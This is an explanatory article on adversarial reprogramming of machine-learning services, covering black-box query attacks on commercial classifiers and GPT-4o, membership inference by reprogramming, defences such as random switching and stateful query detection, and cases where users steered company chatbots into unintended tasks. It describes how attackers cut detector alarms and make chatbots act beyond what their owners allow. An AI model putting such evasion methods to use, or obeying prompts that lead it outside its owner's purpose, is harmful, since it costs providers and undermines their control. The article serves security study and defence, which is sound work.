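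Of these kinds of abuse, the experiments come closest to using a service for something its provider had not planned. In 2020, researchers used adversarial reprogramming to classify brain scans with a commercial service built to detect nudity and violence. They paid for every query, so they did not steal computation. The evidence that reprogramming could solve captchas is indirect. Reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers can read handwritten digits and house numbers, but nobody seems to have published a reprogrammed captcha solver.

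The idea about assistants relied on recurrent networks, some of which can in principle carry out any computation. An attacker who found inputs for a few simple operations, such as raising or lowering a counter, could chain them into a larger program. This remains speculation, and the technique is now largely unnecessary because the language models behind today's assistants accept new tasks in plain words.

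Parasitic computing is a precedent for stealing computation. In the first demonstration in 2001, Barabási and colleagues had web servers check candidate solutions to a logic problem, but sending the network messages took more work than the servers saved. Reprogramming a model is likewise useful for stealing computation only if it saves the attacker more work than it takes. Unlike the input to a "weird machine", an adversarial program cannot run the attacker's own code, so the attacker gets only the model's usual labels or scores.

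### What an attacker needs

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate gradients directly to fit the adversarial program, but can also run the model on their own hardware, so using the hosted copy only saves them the cost of computation. An attacker without the weights needs either many queries or a similar public model on which to fit the program first.

Attackers also need labelled examples of the new task and outputs detailed enough to estimate a gradient. The examples take effort to collect, and an attacker who has them could use them to train a small classifier of their own. Estimating a gradient means measuring how the scores respond to small changes in the input. If a service returns only its top label, most small changes don't alter the output.

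Finally, the task has to be worth more than the attack costs. The attacker pays to fit the adversarial program only once, but every later use takes another query, which costs money unless the service is free. The tasks on which reprogramming works best also tend to need little computation. A small linear classifier can recognize most MNIST digits, so nobody has much reason to use someone else's large network for that without permission.

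### Black-box reprogramming in 2020

Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) showed in *Transfer Learning without Knowing* that queries alone are enough to fit a program. Their method, BAR, compares the model's scores before and after small random changes to the program and averages the results to estimate the gradient. With q random changes, each training image takes q + 1 queries. On a Microsoft service, 930 training images and q = 10 required 930 × 11 = 10,230 queries.

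On a model that they ran themselves, this restriction cost little. A ResNet-50 reached 70.3 per cent accuracy at detecting autism from brain scans with BAR, and 73.0 per cent when the researchers used exact gradients. They then tried commercial services:

| Service and original task | New task | Queries | Accuracy (per cent) | Cost (US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, detecting nudity | Autism | 24,000 | 65.7 | 23.20 |
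| Clarifai, moderating content | Autism | 23,800 | 67.3 | 23.04 |
| Clarifai, moderating content | Diabetic eye disease | 26,400 | 72.8 | 31.68 |
| Microsoft Custom Vision, traffic signs | Autism | 10,230 | 67.8 | 20.46 |

Tsai and colleagues give the Microsoft result as 67.8 per cent in their table and 69.15 per cent in their text. Both figures are well above the 51 per cent that guessing would achieve, since about half the people in the data set have autism. But each test set contained only about 104 people, so a single test has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

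The result for eye disease may mean very little. In the public data set that supplied the images, about 73 per cent show no disease. If the test images had the same mix, a program that labelled every image "no disease" would have done equally well.

These experiments show that someone can reprogram a commercial service for the price of a meal, but they do not show why an attacker would want to. Custom Vision trains classifiers on pictures that customers upload, so anyone with the brain scans and their labels could have trained an autism classifier there directly.

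### Query-based reprogramming on newer services

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, tested BAR and a later method, BlackVIP, on three more recent models, including LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. BlackVIP uses a small network to generate a different pattern for each image. The new task was to sort satellite pictures from the EuroSAT dataset into ten classes, with 16 labelled examples per class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the total cost in US dollars in brackets for the two paid services.

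| Method | LLaVA | GPT-4o | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no program | 40.1 | 59.4 (14.60) | – |
| BAR | 34.1 | 59.1 (72.20) | 68.1 (48.10) |
| BlackVIP | 39.4 | 60.1 (101.00) | 72.1 (67.30) |
| AReS (program fitted to a local model) | 73.1 | 87.2 (0.30) | 83.2 (0.20) |

On GPT-4o, using the programs cost five to seven times as much as asking a plain question and changed accuracy by less than a point. On LLaVA, the programs lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o is less sensitive to the patterns these methods add. In one example, its answer mentioned the alteration to a picture of a flower and still identified the flower correctly.

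The way confidence was measured and the small query budget may also have contributed. GPT-4o does not report class probabilities by default, so the researchers asked it to write down a confidence score for each class, and such scores may not reflect small changes. At the price paid for each test image, the money spent on fitting would have covered about 32,000 queries for BAR and 48,000 for BlackVIP. On LLaVA, BAR used roughly a million queries and BlackVIP roughly ten million, but the larger budgets did not help them there.

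The older methods work on some models if given enough queries. On CLIP, BAR raised average accuracy over ten data sets from 57.2 to 61.4 per cent, and BlackVIP raised it to 62.9. Someone with CLIP's weights could have reached 74.4 per cent. BAR needed 613 million queries for these gains, and BlackVIP needed 754 million. At Clarifai's price of about 1.20 dollars per thousand queries, BAR's would have cost about 735,000 dollars.

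Zhang and colleagues' own method, AReS, avoids the problem by hardly using the hosted model. It sends each of the 160 training images to the hosted model once, trains the last layer of a local model to imitate the answers, and then uses exact gradients to fit a program to the local model. AReS doesn't use the hosted model after the first step, so it copies some of that model's knowledge rather than stealing its computation.

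Most of that accuracy does not depend on the hosted model. With CLIP as the hosted model, AReS reached 85.7 per cent on EuroSAT. The local model reached 80.1 per cent without any queries to CLIP when the researchers fitted a program and retrained the local model's last layer. An attacker with labelled images would therefore usually do better to download a public model than to reprogram a hosted one.

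### Finding out what a model was trained on

More recent work concerns membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record, such as a medical file or a private message, was in a model's training data. Elsayed and colleagues did not list this harm. The usual methods rely on small differences in a model's confidence between data it was trained on and other data. In *Repromia*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) use reprogramming to enlarge those differences. From examples known to be in or out of the training data, they learn one pattern that widens the gap between the two groups' scores, then apply it to new records. The pattern is a soft prompt for language models and a change to the pixels for image generators.

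The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 50 per cent. On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages, the method's AUC for 128-token passages averaged 94.1 per cent across six language models, compared with 86.1 per cent for the best earlier method. When the threshold was set so that only 1 per cent of outside passages were wrongly flagged as training data, the method found 39.1 per cent of the training passages, compared with 18.3 per cent for the earlier method.

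WikiMIA, however, makes such methods look better than they are. It labels passages as training data or not by their date, so a learned prompt may partly be telling old text from new. The MIMIR benchmark draws both groups from the same sources, and most of the advantage disappears there. On the largest model tested with MIMIR, which has 12 billion parameters, the method's AUC averages 57.3 per cent over seven kinds of text, compared with 56.5 per cent for the best earlier method. At the same 1 per cent false-positive rate, the method found 23.8 per cent of the training records in computer code, but only 1.2 to 2.7 per cent in the other kinds of text.

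The results for image generators lie between these extremes. On Stable Diffusion, average AUC rose from 72.4 to 76.1 per cent, and the share of training images found rose from 18.6 to 31.0 per cent.

An outsider would have trouble using this method against a typical hosted chatbot. It requires examples already known to be in or out of the training data, and access to the model's probabilities or losses. It also uses a soft prompt, which a service that accepts only text cannot take. The method is better suited to openly published models and to companies checking their own models for leaks.

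### Defences

No published defence seems to have been tested against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to get round it. Even without such an attacker, adversarial training left Inception V3 as easy to reprogram as before. Long training might help in theory, but it remains untested.

*Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the first defence tested successfully against reprogramming. The defence replaces parts of a network with several parallel versions that have different weights, and randomly selects one version of each part for every input. Two parts with 30 versions each give 900 possible networks, and a program has to work on all of them. In the largest version of the defence, accuracy on the original task fell only from 79.2 to 78.7 per cent.

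Wang and colleagues tried to turn a small CIFAR-10 classifier into a digit reader. An ordinary additive program worked poorly, so they gave the attacker a more flexible input transformation, which reached 95.1 per cent accuracy on the unprotected network. Compared with three other random defences, random switching lowered reprogramming accuracy the most. They assumed that the attacker knew the network's weights. They also tested attackers who average over the random choices or fix them in place, but only for ordinary misclassification, not reprogramming.

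A provider can also limit what the service returns. Zhang and colleagues tested this on AReS, with CLIP as the hosted model. Accuracy on EuroSAT was 85.7 per cent with all ten scores and 80.1 per cent with only the top label and its score. With the top label alone it fell to 70.7 per cent, about the same as the 70.6 per cent from fitting a program to the local model without any queries. Hiding the scores removed the benefit of querying the hosted model, but it also deprives honest customers of useful information. The researchers did not repeat the test with BAR or BlackVIP.

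Limits on queries work differently, because fitting a program through queries means sending many nearly identical images. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* tests a detector that looks for this pattern in four steps:

1. It condenses each image into 256 numbers and stores them under the user's account.
2. It compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones from the same account.
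3. If the average distance is below a threshold, the provider blocks the account.
4. The attacker opens a new account, and the detector starts again with an empty memory.

The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would flag about one in a thousand harmless ImageNet pictures. The detector needs 50 stored images before it can flag a query, so it can catch an attacker at most once in 51 queries. It made 83 to 97 per cent of the possible detections, and the attacker would have needed roughly 780 to 2,270 accounts.

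The attacker can save most of that effort by first fitting the program to a similar public model and then adjusting it with a few queries. In one comparison, on pictures of skin lesions with AlexNet as the target, this reduced the number of detections from 805 to 78, while reprogramming accuracy hardly changed (79.4 and 78.7 per cent). The share of possible detections fell only from 94 to 85 per cent, but that figure makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker cares about the number of accounts needed, which fell by nine tenths.

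The reported query counts match a single pass over the test images, but the fitting procedure in the paper makes ten passes over the training images, so a full attack might set off many more alarms. The researchers also gave the detector unlimited memory and did not test an attacker who disguises the queries. Real customers could trigger false alarms too, because somebody who sends pictures from a fixed camera also produces long runs of similar images.

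Checking each input on its own seems less promising. Elsayed and colleagues hid both program and digit inside an ordinary photograph, with some loss of accuracy, so a filter that looks for a large, brightly coloured frame would miss them. They suggested that more elaborate schemes could make the program harder to detect. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* also points out that it has proved difficult to make single-input checks work against ordinary adversarial examples.

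Defending against membership inference requires other methods. Huang and colleagues added random noise to the outputs of language models, and the strongest noise lowered the attack's AUC from 98.8 to 90.9 per cent for one model and from 89.6 to 78.7 for another. They also tested DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much a model can learn from any single record. Its strictest setting reduced the AUC for image generators from 94.1 to 79.9 per cent on one data set, but only from 92.8 to 91.4 on another. They did not test defences designed specifically against their attack.

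Cleaning the training data would not make a model immune to reprogramming. Englert and Lazić's theorem applies to untrained two-layer networks with random weights, so a network can be susceptible without having learned anything. The theorem does not provide a practical attack, because the construction requires the network's weights and companies do not sell access to such networks.

### Chatbots and other general-purpose models

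Neekhara and colleagues had to turn surnames into strings of unrelated words to reprogram text classifiers. A chatbot built on a general-purpose language model needs no adversarial program, because the user can ask for the new task directly. The provider then has to decide whether the use falls within the purpose for which it offers the chatbot.

People have used company chatbots for unrelated tasks. In December 2023, visitors to the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, got its ChatGPT-based chatbot to write computer code. One visitor also got it to agree to sell a car for a dollar. In January 2024, the parcel company DPD switched off part of its chatbot after a customer prompted it to swear and write a poem about how bad the company was.

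These cases resemble two of the harms that Elsayed and colleagues foresaw, because the companies paid for computation that did not serve them and the chatbots did things their owners would not have allowed. The cases were mostly pranks and are not evidence of large-scale theft. But they happened on live services and took no technical skill, and no one has shown the same for adversarial programs.

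The defences described above would do little to stop this kind of use. A request for computer code is ordinary text with no unusual pattern for a filter to detect, and a user may need to send only one. The provider has to restrict the chatbot to certain topics or limit how much each visitor can use it. A topic restriction must still allow unusual but legitimate questions from customers.

### How security guides classify reprogramming

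Early guides treated reprogramming as a separate technique. *Security Matters*, a 2018 survey of adversarial machine learning by Li, Li and colleagues, placed it under "derived topics" and described it as a combination of transfer learning and adversarial behaviour. In 2019, Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* listed it as a deliberate attack on machine-learning systems, separate from adversarial examples and membership inference.

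*AI Product Security* (2023), a guide for developers, also gives reprogramming its own entry. It recommends protecting the model's parameters, updating the model regularly and watching for unusual behaviour once it is in use. It adds that defensive distillation, another protection against adversarial examples, may increase the computation an attack needs but does not remove the weakness.

For generative models, the 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy has a broader category that covers misuse in which someone gets round the restrictions an owner has placed on a system. The chatbot cases fit this category more easily than they fit reprogramming, because the category depends on what the owner allows and not on how the user constructed the input.
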